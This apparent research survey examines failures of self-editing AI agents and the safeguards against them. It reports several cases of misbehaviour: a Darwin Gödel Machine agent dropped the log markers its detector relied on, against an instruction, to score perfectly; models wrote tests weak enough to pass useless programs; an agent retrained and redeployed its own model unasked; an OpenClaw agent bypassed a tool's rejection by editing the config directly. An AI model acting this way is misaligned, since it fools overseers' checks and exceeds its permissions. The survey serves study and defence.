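The rate is this low partly because of how the agent handles errors. If an action causes an error, the agent skips the remaining actions in the series and moves on to the next step, keeping the error message. Faulty code therefore usually wastes one step instead of ending the run. When Yin and colleagues removed this mechanism, accuracy on MGSM fell from 64.2% to 49.4%, a bigger drop than when they removed any of the agent's other three starting tools. They were measuring accuracy, not whether the agent kept running, but the drop suggests that the agent often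 wrote code that failed.

Error handling can't help if the edit breaks the code that takes the next step. Yin and colleagues report that the unexpected terminations typically happened when the agent changed its own improvement module. The temporary drops were less serious because the agent could still edit itself, and it often changed its approach or went back to an earlier method.

In the main experiments, each optimisation run had at most 30 iterations. If each of the 100 trials lasted 30 iterations and every iteration carried the same risk, a 4% termination rate per trial would be about 0.14% per iteration. At that rate, an agent would survive 1,000 iterations only about a quarter of the time. The experiments used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the exact rate is mainly of historical interest.

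### Viability in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs

Single attempts failed far more often in the Darwin Gödel Machine. He calculated viability, the share of attempted self-edits that yield a working agent, from logs that Zhang and colleagues released with their code. An agent counts as working if it compiles and passes the ten-task editing test that they use for admission to the archive.

In the main runs, each agent edited itself. In a comparison, the initial agent made every edit, including edits to much later versions.

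| Benchmark | Viability when each agent edits itself | Viability when the initial agent makes every edit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 49% | 33% |
| Polyglot | 75% | 23% |

About half of the attempts in the main run on SWE-bench failed, but the outer program discarded the failed versions, so none stopped the system. The outer program also did the scoring, so we can't tell from the logs how often an agent with an internal measure would have preferred a broken version.

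An attempt could fail without a fatal edit if the parent ran out of time before it finished a usable change. A version that passed the test could also contain a fault that the ten tasks did not trigger. The 51% failure rate therefore only roughly indicates how many edits were fatal.

The same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the edits in both columns, so the difference must come from the code around it. One plausible explanation is that the initial agent could only replace whole files, while later agents in the main run had tools for changing a few lines. Rewriting a whole file gives the model more chances to damage unrelated code, especially as the file grows. He's analysis does not test this explanation.

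The trends within the SWE-bench runs are consistent with this. When the initial agent made the edits, the share that produced a working version fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second. Under self-editing, the share rose from 43% to 55%. Each half had only about 40 attempts, so the rise is roughly five extra working versions and could easily be chance.

There is better evidence that the initial agent is much less likely to produce a working version when it edits a higher-scoring parent. In a model fitted to 322 attempts pooled from both benchmarks, each additional 10 percentage points of parent score cut the odds of success by about 61%. That would lower a 42% chance of success to about 22%. Self-editing agents showed no such decline.

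Zhang and colleagues attribute the main run's better result (50% on SWE-bench, against 39% with the fixed editor) to agents that become better at improving themselves. The analysis by He supports the narrower claim that self-editing kept more of the edits viable. Higher-scoring agents did not make edits that raised the score by more. If 43% of edits are viable at the start, making every edit viable would produce only about 2.3 times as many working versions per attempt.

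### Edits to code that everything depends on

Some kinds of edit fail more often than others. In some SWE-bench rounds, one general goal was to keep the agent from exceeding its context limit, the most text its language model can take in at once.

Only 6 of the 34 attempts with this goal (18%) produced a version that worked and went on to at least 50 test tasks, compared with 40% of other attempts. This standard is stricter than viability because it also excludes working versions that got no further than the first ten tasks. A goal about avoiding empty answers made little difference, with 32% of those attempts meeting the standard compared with 36% of the others.

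He does not explain why the context goal did so badly. But to use less context, an agent will often have to change the code that assembles or shortens its conversation with the model, and every later step relies on that code. Most of Gödel Agent's terminations similarly followed changes to the module that controlled all its later edits.

All six surviving versions exceeded the context limit less often than their parents. An agent that judged this kind of edit only by the versions it could fully test would therefore count six successes out of six and leave out the 28 attempts that were never fully tested. This is a milder form of the zero-task mistake, because missing results again make a dangerous edit look good.

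### A run that stayed alive but hardly improved

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without an archive. Each new version replaced its parent as long as it could still edit code, whatever its score. Otherwise, the system kept the latest version that could edit code. A version that failed immediately therefore could not end the run, but a working version that solved fewer tasks could replace its parent.

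On SWE-bench, this run started at 20% and never scored above 23.3% in 80 iterations. He used the run to estimate how much a typical working edit helps when nobody selects for score. In simulations with plausible amounts of noise, an average gain of more than about half a percentage point per working edit would very probably have produced a higher peak.

The edits in the main run were not much better on average. A typical edit fixed about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6. In simulations of that run where working edits had no average effect, the median best score was still 51%, close to the real system's 50%. Selection by score could therefore explain the whole rise, although this does not prove that it did. The test for working agents kept both runs going, but only the run that also selected for score made much progress.

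### Counts from newer systems

Ren and colleagues report that 41 of 48 new versions passed the first check in one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much newer model. Six of the seven rejections were false alarms from an overcautious type check, and the seventh was for changing a file that was off limits. So none of the recorded reasons was a genuine failure to compile or load.

This looks much better than 49%, but the two tests differ. A Darwin Gödel Machine version had to edit code in real tasks, while a version in this run only had to compile, load and follow some rules. The figures fit with newer models breaking their own code less often, but they don't show how much less.

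Ren and colleagues applied a stricter check to the seven versions that combined changes from several others, and five passed. One of the other two broke a rule about the order of tool calls, and many language-model services reject a conversation in which a tool's result is out of place. The other exceeded a limit on the number of calls, and an agent without a working limit may never finish a task.

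The runs without any checks might seem to show directly what happens when an agent adopts everything. But their low average score is a mean over three runs and could have come about in different ways. Suppose one run had ended with an agent that solved nothing, while the other two did as well as usual. The three-run averages would then be two-thirds of the full method's scores:

| Benchmark | Full method | Two-thirds of that | Reported without checks |
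|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 85.6% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.3% | 48.9% | 51.3% |
| Polyglot | 69.3% | 46.2% | 45.3% |

The match is close, but three mediocre agents could produce the same averages as a group in which one agent stopped running, so the averages alone don't show how many agents survived.

In He's own experiments, two small language models edited written instructions instead of a whole program, and a much higher share of the edits were viable. In the main part of the second study, 472 of 480 edits by one model and 480 of 492 by the other were viable. Instructions can still load when they are badly worded, while one wrong character can stop a program from running.

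Even in this study, viability depended on the software around the model. In a pilot, only 86 of the first model's 120 edits were viable. The program that read the model's output was then changed to tolerate missing labels and keep the old text of any section the model left out. With the same model and prompts, the count rose to 117 of 120.

High viability can also mean that the agent changed very little. In another experiment, one of the models could rewrite a small library of helper code, and 357 of 360 complete rewrites were viable, but 186 of these reproduced the existing agent exactly. An edit that changes nothing is very unlikely to break the agent, so a viability figure is more informative alongside the number of edits that changed something.

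### How long an agent would survive

These rates matter most for an agent that edits its only copy, with nothing to check its edits or restart it. Such an agent can't recover from an edit that stops it from running. If each edit works with probability v, the chance that all n edits work is vⁿ.

If each edit has a 49% chance of working, ten edits in a row all work about 0.08% of the time. On average, the agent would make about one successful edit before the fatal one. This calculation treats every failed attempt as fatal, and the 49% comes from agents that were editing copies. An agent designed to edit its only version might make smaller changes, so its rate could be quite different.

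If a check catches 99% of fatal edits and never rejects a working one, about 1% of the edits it accepts are still fatal. Out of 10,000 attempts, 4,900 work and 5,100 are fatal. The check accepts all 4,900 working edits and misses 51 fatal ones, for a total of 4,951 accepted edits. The chance that 100 accepted edits all work is then about 36%.

The other viability figures give the following results.

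| Viability | Ten unchecked edits all work | Fatal share of accepted edits, with the check | 100 accepted edits all work, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.00004% | 3.2% | 4% |
| 33% | 0.002% | 2.0% | 13% |
| 49% | 0.08% | 1.0% | 36% |
| 75% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 72% |

The check helps a lot, but an agent with 49% viability would still probably stop within 100 accepted edits. To have a 99% chance of surviving that many, it would need a check that misses only about one fatal edit in 10,000. Better editing also helps, but raising viability from 49% to 75% reduces the fatal share of accepted edits by only about two-thirds, while using a check that misses one fatal edit in 1,000 instead of one in 100 reduces it by about 90%.

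Real checks also reject some working edits, as the type check did in Ren and colleagues' run. Suppose the check rejects half of the working edits and still misses 51 of the fatal ones. It accepts 2,450 working edits, so the fatal share of accepted edits rises to about 2%, and the chance that 100 accepted edits all work falls to 13%. The chance falls because the agent needs about twice as many attempts to collect 100 accepted edits, and each attempt carries the same risk of letting a fatal edit through.

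These figures all assume that each edit has the same chance of failing, whatever happened before. The fixed editor's decline from 42% to 23% suggests this is wrong in at least some systems. If agents differ in how reliably they edit themselves, the calculation can be far too pessimistic. Suppose half of all agents have a viability of 73% and the other half 25%. The average is still 49%, but about 2% of the agents survive ten unchecked edits instead of 0.08%, and nearly all the survivors come from the more reliable half.

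The check's misses may not be independent either. A check that never restarts the agent will miss every edit that breaks only the startup code. If the agent rarely edited that code, the check could still catch 99% of fatal edits overall, but it would give no protection when the agent did edit it.

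## Edits that pass the checks but do not do the work

An agent that tries many edits and keeps whatever passes its check will probably keep some that do not do what they were meant to do. The number it keeps depends on how common such edits are among those that pass. Some of the best early counts of these edits come from programs that repair other programs.

### Repairs that delete the problem

GenProg is a program that fixes bugs by making random changes to faulty code, running the tests on each variant and producing further variants from the better ones until one passes every test. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that it had fixed 55 out of 105 bugs for about $8 each. The bugs came from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable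 Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014).

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite. Most of the reported patches were not plausible and had been accepted because of errors in the evaluation software. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) gives the patch counts after Qi and colleagues corrected those errors.

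| System | Bugs with a correct patch | Bugs with a plausible but incorrect patch | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 2 | 16 | 11% |
| RSRepair | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| AE | 3 | 24 | 11% |

GenProg had plausible patches for 18 bugs instead of 55, and correct patches for two. Most of the plausible patches, including all the correct ones, amounted to a single deletion of functionality. This makes sense if a bug shows up as a crash in one feature. Deleting the feature stops the crash, and the tests will pass unless one of them checks that the feature works.

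Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only delete or skip code. It produced at least as many correct patches as each of the other three, according to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019). Deleting code is sometimes the right repair. In an example from PHP in *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020), Kali's patch had the same effect as the developers' fix, which removed a whole "if" statement. A check that banned deletions would therefore reject some good edits.

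None of these systems needed a goal of fooling the tests to produce incorrect patches that passed. Correct patches were rare among the possible changes, and incorrect patches that passed were more common, so a search that stopped at the first passing patch usually stopped at an incorrect one. Better tests make a passing patch more likely to be correct. A later study of GenProg and RSRepair on 998 bugs found that test suites that covered more of the code led to better patches, and that patches fitted too closely to the tests often broke functions that the tests hardly covered.

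GenProg repaired other people's programs, so a bad patch could not stop GenProg itself. An agent that edited itself under the same kind of check would not have that protection. Suppose its harness has 50 functions and its tests exercise 45 of them. The agent can delete any of the other five and still pass. If it deletes the one that restarts it after a power cut, it will run until the next power cut and then stay off.

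### The missing markers

GenProg left the tests unchanged, but in one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent changed the records that an outside program used to calculate its score.

The experiment began with a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that no self-edit had caused. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, without calling the tool. In one log, it wrote that six database tests had all passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues wanted to find out whether the Darwin Gödel Machine could fix this fault by editing its agents.

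Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model must have imitated a tool call. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for having no imitated calls in its log. If it had none, it could earn up to one more point for using tools every time it called the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

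In 150 iterations, the system found two promising agents. One scored 1.67 by improving the record of tool use and removing invented calls from the model's text. The other scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers that the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them, and logged tool calls in a different format. The model still invented tool calls, but the detector could no longer find them.

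The score did not reveal the problem, because the worse solution scored higher. The problem was visible in the code change, which the system had saved and Zhang and colleagues print in full. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a structured format instead of text markers, so it may have started as an attempt to tidy the log. Whatever its purpose, the change raised the score, much as EURISKO's H59 gained Worth by adding its name to a list.

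Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the score more often when they could read the checking code. They had hidden the code here, but that did not prevent the problem because the score still depended on a log that the agents wrote.

This agent still ran and could attempt coding tasks, but it failed at the one thing the experiment was supposed to improve. Its score did not show that failure, so this is close to a silent failure.

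### Agents that write their own tests

An agent has even more control if it writes the tests. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, using programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the current program, its tests and their results, then rewrote both the program and the tests. The tests scored the program from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues also measured how well the program actually played in a hidden evaluation with slightly altered rules. For example, the game might sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

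Seven models each tried five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 on their own tests, but 15 played worse than a program that chose actions at random.

| Game | Score on its own tests | Points in the hidden evaluation | Random play | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.00 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Pong | 1.00 | −21.0 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.00 | 271.8 | 148.0 | 1,668.7 |
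| Seaquest | 1.00 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 42,054.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.00 | 879.0 | 307.3 | 6,951.6 |

Six of the seven models ended with a score of −21 in Pong, which means losing every point. Even a paddle that never moved could not score lower. The altered rules explain some of the gap between the two kinds of score, since a program can play well under one set of rules and less well under another, but they probably don't explain why a program would lose every point.

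Some models never found a good program and wrote tests too easy to reveal this. Others found one but made it worse with later edits. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program scored 17.6, then 7.5, then 18.1, and finished at 12.2. The pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100% throughout.

Guo and colleagues tried to fix this by adding rules. One let the models change the tests only to make them stricter, and another required each new program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, each rule led to a worse final program than no rule for four of the six models compared. A model can make its tests stricter about situations that rarely arise, and a program can beat a trivial opponent while playing worse than its predecessor.

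A sealed audit worked better. A fixed outside program ran the new and old versions in hidden games, rejected the new one if it was clearly worse, and gave the model only its decision to accept or reject the edit. All six models ended with a better Breakout program than without protection. For Gemini-3-Flash, the average rose from 7.9 to 30.0.

These runs did not all consider the same number of candidates, so Guo and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison of four models with that number held equal. The average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the sealed audit. It was 13.9 when candidates were accepted or rejected using the model's own tests and a rejection restored the earlier program together with its tests. So about 80% of the improvement did not need an outside audit. This weakens their conclusion that an agent needs some signal beyond its control, although the audit's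 advantage was larger in the other Breakout results.

### How much an agent's own evidence can establish

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on what an agent can learn from its own tests. A rule for accepting edits can make two kinds of mistake. Let α be the chance that it rejects a harmless edit and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then:

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Total variation (TV) measures how differently the evidence is distributed after a harmless edit and after a harmful one. It is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any particular evidence the agent might see.

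The rule accepts an edit when certain evidence appears. That evidence appears with probability 1 − α if the edit is harmless and β if it is harmful. The difference, 1 − α − β, cannot be greater than TV, and rearranging this gives the inequality.

Suppose 95% of harmless edits pass the agent's tests, but so do 85% of harmful ones, and the agent has no other evidence. TV is then 0.10, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.90. If the agent accepts every edit that passes, it rejects 5% of harmless edits (α = 0.05) and accepts 85% of harmful ones (β = 0.85). It can lower β by rejecting more edits, but α then rises by at least as much.

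The limit applies to any evidence, including an outside audit, so moving a test outside the agent helps only if the test becomes better at separating good edits from bad ones. In one of Guo and colleagues' longer runs, the agent adopted an edit that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered true performance from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the agent kept the worse program.

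The inequality also applies to an agent that must prove its edits are safe but can change what it has to prove. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running self-improving agents, points out that an agent could weaken a theorem or add an assumption instead of improving the system. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer be good evidence that the edit was safe.

Some designs let the evaluator change but tie it to outside judgements. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the programs that grade proofs and review code evolve along with the agents that write them, but they must stay consistent with existing grades and accept-or-reject decisions. This constraint matters because language models used as judges tend to favour their own text, even when it is worse.

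In Guo and colleagues' study, the models edited a game-playing program while the software that ran the editing rounds stayed the same, so even the worst edit could not prevent the next round. The study is strong evidence that self-written tests can approve useless programs, but it could not have produced an edit that stopped the agent doing the editing.

A self-improving system can also fail to improve even when it isn't exploiting a measure. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent meant to learn from its earlier runs. The results of its first 16 runs never reached its memory, because two programs that collected results looked only at top-level runs. The agent kept working on its problems but learned nothing from those runs. People had written the faulty code, so this was not a self-edit, but a self-edit to the same code could easily cause the same fault.

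### Damaged weights still run

A program with a missing bracket fails to load, but a network with badly damaged weights will usually load and produce output. Weights are numbers, and a computer can multiply any numbers as long as the tables that hold them have the right shape. A check that starts the model and waits for some text will therefore pass the damaged network.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that damaging a small part of a model can badly impair it. In a copy of a model with 27 billion weights, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix with random numbers about 200 times as large as the matrix's usual entries. The copy still wrote answers but solved almost none of its maths problems.

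If an edit to an agent's weights leaves the model unable to write a valid tool call, the damage is fatal even though no process ends. Edits to weights can therefore cause failures that are both silent and fatal.

### Training on agreement

A language model can train on its own answers without anyone telling it which are correct. In one common method, the model answers a question several times, a program treats the most frequent answer as correct, and training rewards the model for giving that answer. This reward is an internal measure because it depends only on the model's own output.

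Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model this way and tested it on competition problems outside its training set. Its best score was about twice its score before training. With longer training, performance could collapse.

Majority voting explains both results. Suppose the model answers a question five times, each answer is right with probability 60%, and all the wrong answers are the same. The majority will be right about 68% of the time, so training mostly pushes the model towards the right answer. If each answer is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 68% of the time, and training mostly pushes the model towards the wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, with an idealised reward of this kind, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not it is correct.

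The reward does not require the model to read the question. A model that answered "1" to everything would always agree with itself and get the full reward, but it would be nearly useless because it would be right only when the answer was 1.

Shafayat and colleagues found that stopping early prevents the collapse. One can decide when to stop by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. This works because the answers don't change when the model does.

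Newer methods try to make the votes more reliable. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong answer becomes the majority. Other methods compare answers to related questions, or use a second, more slowly changing model as a teacher. According to the survey, these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

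The collapse is closer to a silent failure than a fatal one. These experiments measured answers to maths problems, so they don't show whether a collapsed model could still run an agent. A model that gave the same short answer to every input couldn't run one, but a model that had lost much of its mathematical ability might still call tools correctly.

### Edits to a few weights

People also change a model's weights directly, for example to correct one fact. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2024) reported that a single such edit could ruin a model's performance on unrelated tasks. A test of only the corrected fact would miss this damage. Researchers developed the editing methods in that study, but recent models can also choose such edits themselves.

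Fan and colleagues gave language models of four sizes access to copies of their own weights. Each model received its graded answers to practice problems and could write Python code to change the copy. It could run the copy or the original up to 20 times and compare their answers to the same problems. Fan and colleagues blocked ordinary training, so each model had to work out the new weights by reasoning and experiment. It then submitted its edit or withdrew it.

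| Weights | What the model did | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Unchanged |
| 4 billion | Tried several edits, then withdrew them | Unchanged |
| 9 billion | Submitted an edit after 18 tests | Fell from 47.5% to 0.0% |
| 27 billion, first session | Withdrew an edit that failed its tests | Unchanged |
| 27 billion, second session | Submitted an edit that its tests favoured | Rose from 57.2% to 58.3% |

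The 9-billion-weight model came closest to adopting a fatal edit. The edit changed only a copy, so the model kept working. If the edit had replaced the weights the model was running on, the model would have solved none of the test problems and might well have been unable to make another edit.

But Fan and colleagues report that the model submitted the edit despite its test results, so a high score was not the reason. The session's rules may have contributed. A session ended once the model had used its 20 runs, as it had here. Any edit still on disk then counted as submitted, so a model could withdraw only by leaving no edit there. An agent that kept its old weights by default would be safer when it ran out of time.

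The larger model's behaviour partly supports the view that a competent agent will reject a fatal edit. It withdrew the edit that failed and kept one with favourable test results. In later sessions, Fan and colleagues added a single test on reserved practice problems before the model decided. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight such sessions, and its best edit raised accuracy to 63.8%.

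The comparison covers one family of models and very few sessions for each size, so the effect of size could be smaller than it looks. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by an automated newsroom, reported no independent replication as of 26 November. Each session also started from the original weights, so the eight sessions don't show whether a model could safely make eight edits, each on top of the last.

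### Forgetting, and an agent that replaced its own model

Many weight edits in a row can do harm even if each one teaches the model what it was meant to. A network that trains on new material often gets worse at what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, has a language model write its own training data and then trains the model on it. Zweiger and colleagues found that performance on earlier material gradually declined as the model made more updates, though it did not collapse completely. Testing only the newest material could have missed this decline.

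The risk is greater when the model that learns a new task also runs the agent. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an agent that changed such a shared model without being told to. Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems, used the same model for a coding agent and for an application that the agent maintained. The application translated English into an invented query language called kelp, and initially got none of the test queries right.

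Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle kelp queries correctly. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model, but the request did not mention training. The agent decided that the model was the problem, trained it further and deployed the new version. Every later instance of the agent also ran on that version.

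Agents were more likely to propose training if they had the weights and the tools for it, and less likely if there was an obvious way to fix the application's code. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the model came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Irregular had planted six invented values in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them, including a fake API key. In another test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent retrained the model, which then stopped refusing.

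These are serious changes, but neither made the agent worse at its work. TechRadar's account of the results mentions no replacement that impaired the agent. The difficulty in completing updates is weak evidence of impairment, because an update that fails before deployment leaves the old model in use.

The arrangement could still produce an edit that scores very well but stops the agent. Suppose further training raised accuracy on kelp queries from 0% to 95%, but also taught the model to answer every request in kelp, including the harness's request for the agent's next action. The next instance of the agent would load this model and be unable to call any tools. To catch the problem before adopting the edit, the agent would need to test the new model in its own job of choosing actions and calling tools, as well as in the application.

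### Why most of the evidence is about silent failure

None of these experiments recorded an agent that adopted a self-edit for its high score and then stopped running. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent without markers and the programs with self-written tests all ran well enough to be measured. Their scores are much stronger evidence than EURISKO's history that a measure can favour a useless edit, but they don't show how often a measure favours an edit that stops the agent.

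When a check runs each version before accepting it, most of the bad edits it accepts are likely to be silent failures, which leave the agent running but useless, rather than fatal edits, which leave it unable to run. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 edits, of which 600 work, 300 are fatal and 100 are silent failures. If the check catches 99% of the fatal edits and half of the silent failures, it accepts 3 fatal edits and 50 silent failures. Silent failures then make up about 94% of the bad edits it accepts, even though fatal edits were three times as common among the candidates.

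The 3 fatal edits may still matter more if the agent edits its only copy.

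## How a broken agent can be detected and restored

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits copies of its agents, so a broken version cannot take the whole system offline. Some agents in everyday use edit their only copy. OpenClaw, for example, is a program that runs language-model agents on a user's computer and connects them to chat apps. The agents work only while its central process, the gateway, is running, and they can edit the gateway's configuration file. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the gateway does not start if this file is invalid, so an agent that adds one unrecognised setting can shut itself down at the next restart.

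### An agent that stopped itself twice

*I Broke the Gateway (Twice)* is a blog post in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, about events around 10 February, apparently in 2026. The agent's owner, "P", asked it in Telegram to send a link to a WhatsApp group. OpenClaw did not let a Telegram session send WhatsApp messages. After four failed attempts, the agent found an example in OpenClaw's help pages of a setting that would lift the restriction.

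The agent tried to add the setting with *config.patch*, a tool for changing the configuration, but the tool twice rejected the edit as invalid. The agent decided the tool was probably too strict, so it wrote the setting into the configuration file with Python and restarted the gateway. The gateway did not recognise the setting and failed to start.

P ran OpenClaw's repair command, which removed the setting. The gateway ran for about three seconds and crashed again because the setting was back in the file. According to the agent, its own session still held the bad configuration and wrote it back. P then stopped the gateway completely, deleted the 11 lines by hand and restarted the gateway. Afterwards the agent looked up where the setting belonged, one level away from where the example had put it, and config.patch accepted it there.

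This is a single account with no independent confirmation, and a language model apparently wrote it. But it includes the error message and the deleted lines, and the refusal to start matches OpenClaw's documentation. The reason for the second crash is less certain, because the agent may have guessed it.

If the account is accurate, the agent's only check rated the edit invalid and the agent adopted it anyway, so a favourable score was not the reason. This counts against relying on foresight in present agents, because this one had a correct warning before it acted.

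### The restart loop and other reports

An agent can also get stuck after a valid edit if the edit triggers a restart. SynapseAI's *Bug* (2026), a page on a site that collects agent errors, relays a report from OpenClaw's issue tracker dated 13 March. A user asks an agent to set up a new model provider. The agent writes the settings, which restarts the gateway and kills the agent before it finishes. The request is still in the queue after the restart, so the agent writes the settings again and triggers another restart.

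The gateway starts properly every time, so checking only for a successful start would not reveal the loop. The agent could break the loop by checking whether the configuration file already contains the settings before writing them. The page lists two cruder workarounds, which are to delete the file after each restart or to have the user make the change.

The sequence is plausible, but a coding agent filed the report on a user's behalf, and SynapseAI's summary includes no logs. The report is therefore weak evidence about the exact cause, and it doesn't show how often the loop occurs.

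Owners and developers have described other failures:

- In *My AI Broke Its Own Gateway* (2026), an owner watched an assistant try to repair its gateway's configuration. Each fix broke something else, and by the third round the gateway was refusing every device on the network. The assistant was still sending confident messages.
- *One Bad Key Took Down My Entire Stack* (2026) describes a setting that contained plain text where OpenClaw expected a structured value. It stopped every scheduled job and every Telegram message.
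- A developer known as jzOcb, in *Config Guard*, lists five failures from a single day, 4 February 2026. In one, an agent wrote a model's name with a dot instead of a hyphen. In another, a change silently deleted the Telegram settings.

These accounts show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how often, because nobody counted the edits that went well. jzOcb was also promoting a tool to prevent such failures.

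The accounts conflict on whether config.patch validates settings. The February agent found that it rejected an invalid setting, while jzOcb writes that it skipped validation altogether. SynapseAI's *Invalid config key in config.patch crashes gateway on every restart (no validation)* relays a report that matches jzOcb's account. Different versions of OpenClaw may have behaved differently.

### What OpenClaw checks now

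OpenClaw now checks every configuration change against a schema, which lists the settings that exist and the type of value each takes. It checks changes made through its own tools before they reach the configuration file. These tools also block any write that would shrink the file by more than half. OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks* explains that the program saves a rejected version in a separate file so someone can inspect it.

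An agent can still edit the file directly, as the February agent did. If the edit is invalid, the running gateway ignores it and keeps using the last settings it accepted. But the bad file stays on disk, and according to OpenClaw's *Config hot reload*, a restart reads the same file. An agent could therefore break its configuration, work normally for days and then fail to start after a power cut.

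After each successful start, the gateway also saves a last-known-good copy of its configuration, but someone has to run the repair command to restore it. The February agent's direct edit and restart would therefore probably still take it offline today.

Automatic restoration would end such an outage within seconds, but it could also reverse a change the owner wanted, such as blocking someone's access. Restoring the old copy and telling the owner would be a reasonable compromise.

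The saved copy can itself be broken if the test for saving it misses a fault. If a change deletes the Telegram settings but leaves the file valid, the gateway may start successfully and save that file as the new last-known-good copy.

Two other changes make the restart loop less likely. According to OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation, its tools can write to the configuration at most three times per minute, and restarts must be at least 30 seconds apart. This slows a loop but doesn't end it, since it still allows up to 120 restarts an hour. The more useful change is that new model-provider settings now take effect without a restart.

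OpenClaw has also restricted what its agents may change. According to GitHub's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), a security advisory published in May, an agent can now use the configuration tool to change only a short list of settings, mainly prompts, models and when to respond to mentions. The restriction applies only to the tool, so an agent that can run scripts under the owner's account may still be able to edit the configuration file directly.

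### What each safeguard catches

Validation deals with only some of the ways an edit can stop an agent. The following safeguards cover more of them.

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse and load checks | Syntax errors, missing modules, unknown settings | Later crashes, endless loops, useless versions | Seconds of computing time |
| Trial run in a separate process | Crashes at startup, and endless loops if the run has a time limit | Failures that need live data, a second start or a longer run | A separate environment, plus model calls |
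| Test that the new version can make and undo an edit | Loss of the ability to self-edit | Faults unrelated to editing | A few model calls and another start |
| Heartbeat with a time limit | Crashes and hangs after adoption | An agent that sends signals but does no work | Some downtime before detection, and false alarms |
| Automatic rollback | Nothing by itself, but it reverses failures that other checks detect | Damage outside the saved state | Storage, and possibly the loss of later changes |
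| Supervisor and tests the agent cannot write to | Tampering with scores, tests or saved versions | Mistakes in the supervisor or the tests | Separate permissions and maintenance |
| Held-out tasks | Versions that run but do poor work | Work that the tasks do not cover, and small declines | Usually the most model calls |

### Checks before adoption

A load check can test more than whether code imports. In *Learning from Research* (2026), a coding agent adds mechanisms from research papers to a harness. Short probes then check that the new code imports, fits the harness's interface, can create and reload its files, and produces a valid action. The last of these probes is a very short trial run. The coding agent repairs any errors until the probes pass or its repair budget runs out.

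A full trial should start the new version in a fresh process. If the old process loads the new code instead, the code may depend on something in memory that will be gone after a restart.

*First Light* describes how Loom, a small self-modifying agent, detects and undoes broken edits. A supervisor starts a copy of the agent in its own virtual machine, where the copy edits the code and reports that it has finished. The main agent then runs 90 tests outside the virtual machine. If they pass, it promotes the new version, and if not, it rolls back.

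Many of Loom's early failures came from the supervisor. It did not pass on the key for the language-model service, so copies started and then hung. It started the time limit before the virtual machine had finished booting. It also treated a single unanswered status request as a failure. A trial can therefore reject a sound edit because the test environment is broken.

After the developers fixed these problems, five attempts in a row succeeded, taking 36 seconds on average. The tasks were trivial, such as adding a comment or creating a text file, so these successes are little evidence about harder edits. *First Light* acknowledges that a subtle fault in the agent's main loop could pass all 90 tests.

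A supervisor can test whether a new version can still edit itself by asking it to change one line in a scratch copy of its own code, start the result, and then restore the original line. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first ten tasks check that a new version can edit code, but not that it can undo an edit. The test should also include the files that matter most, because an agent that can edit its search tool may still be unable to edit its startup code.

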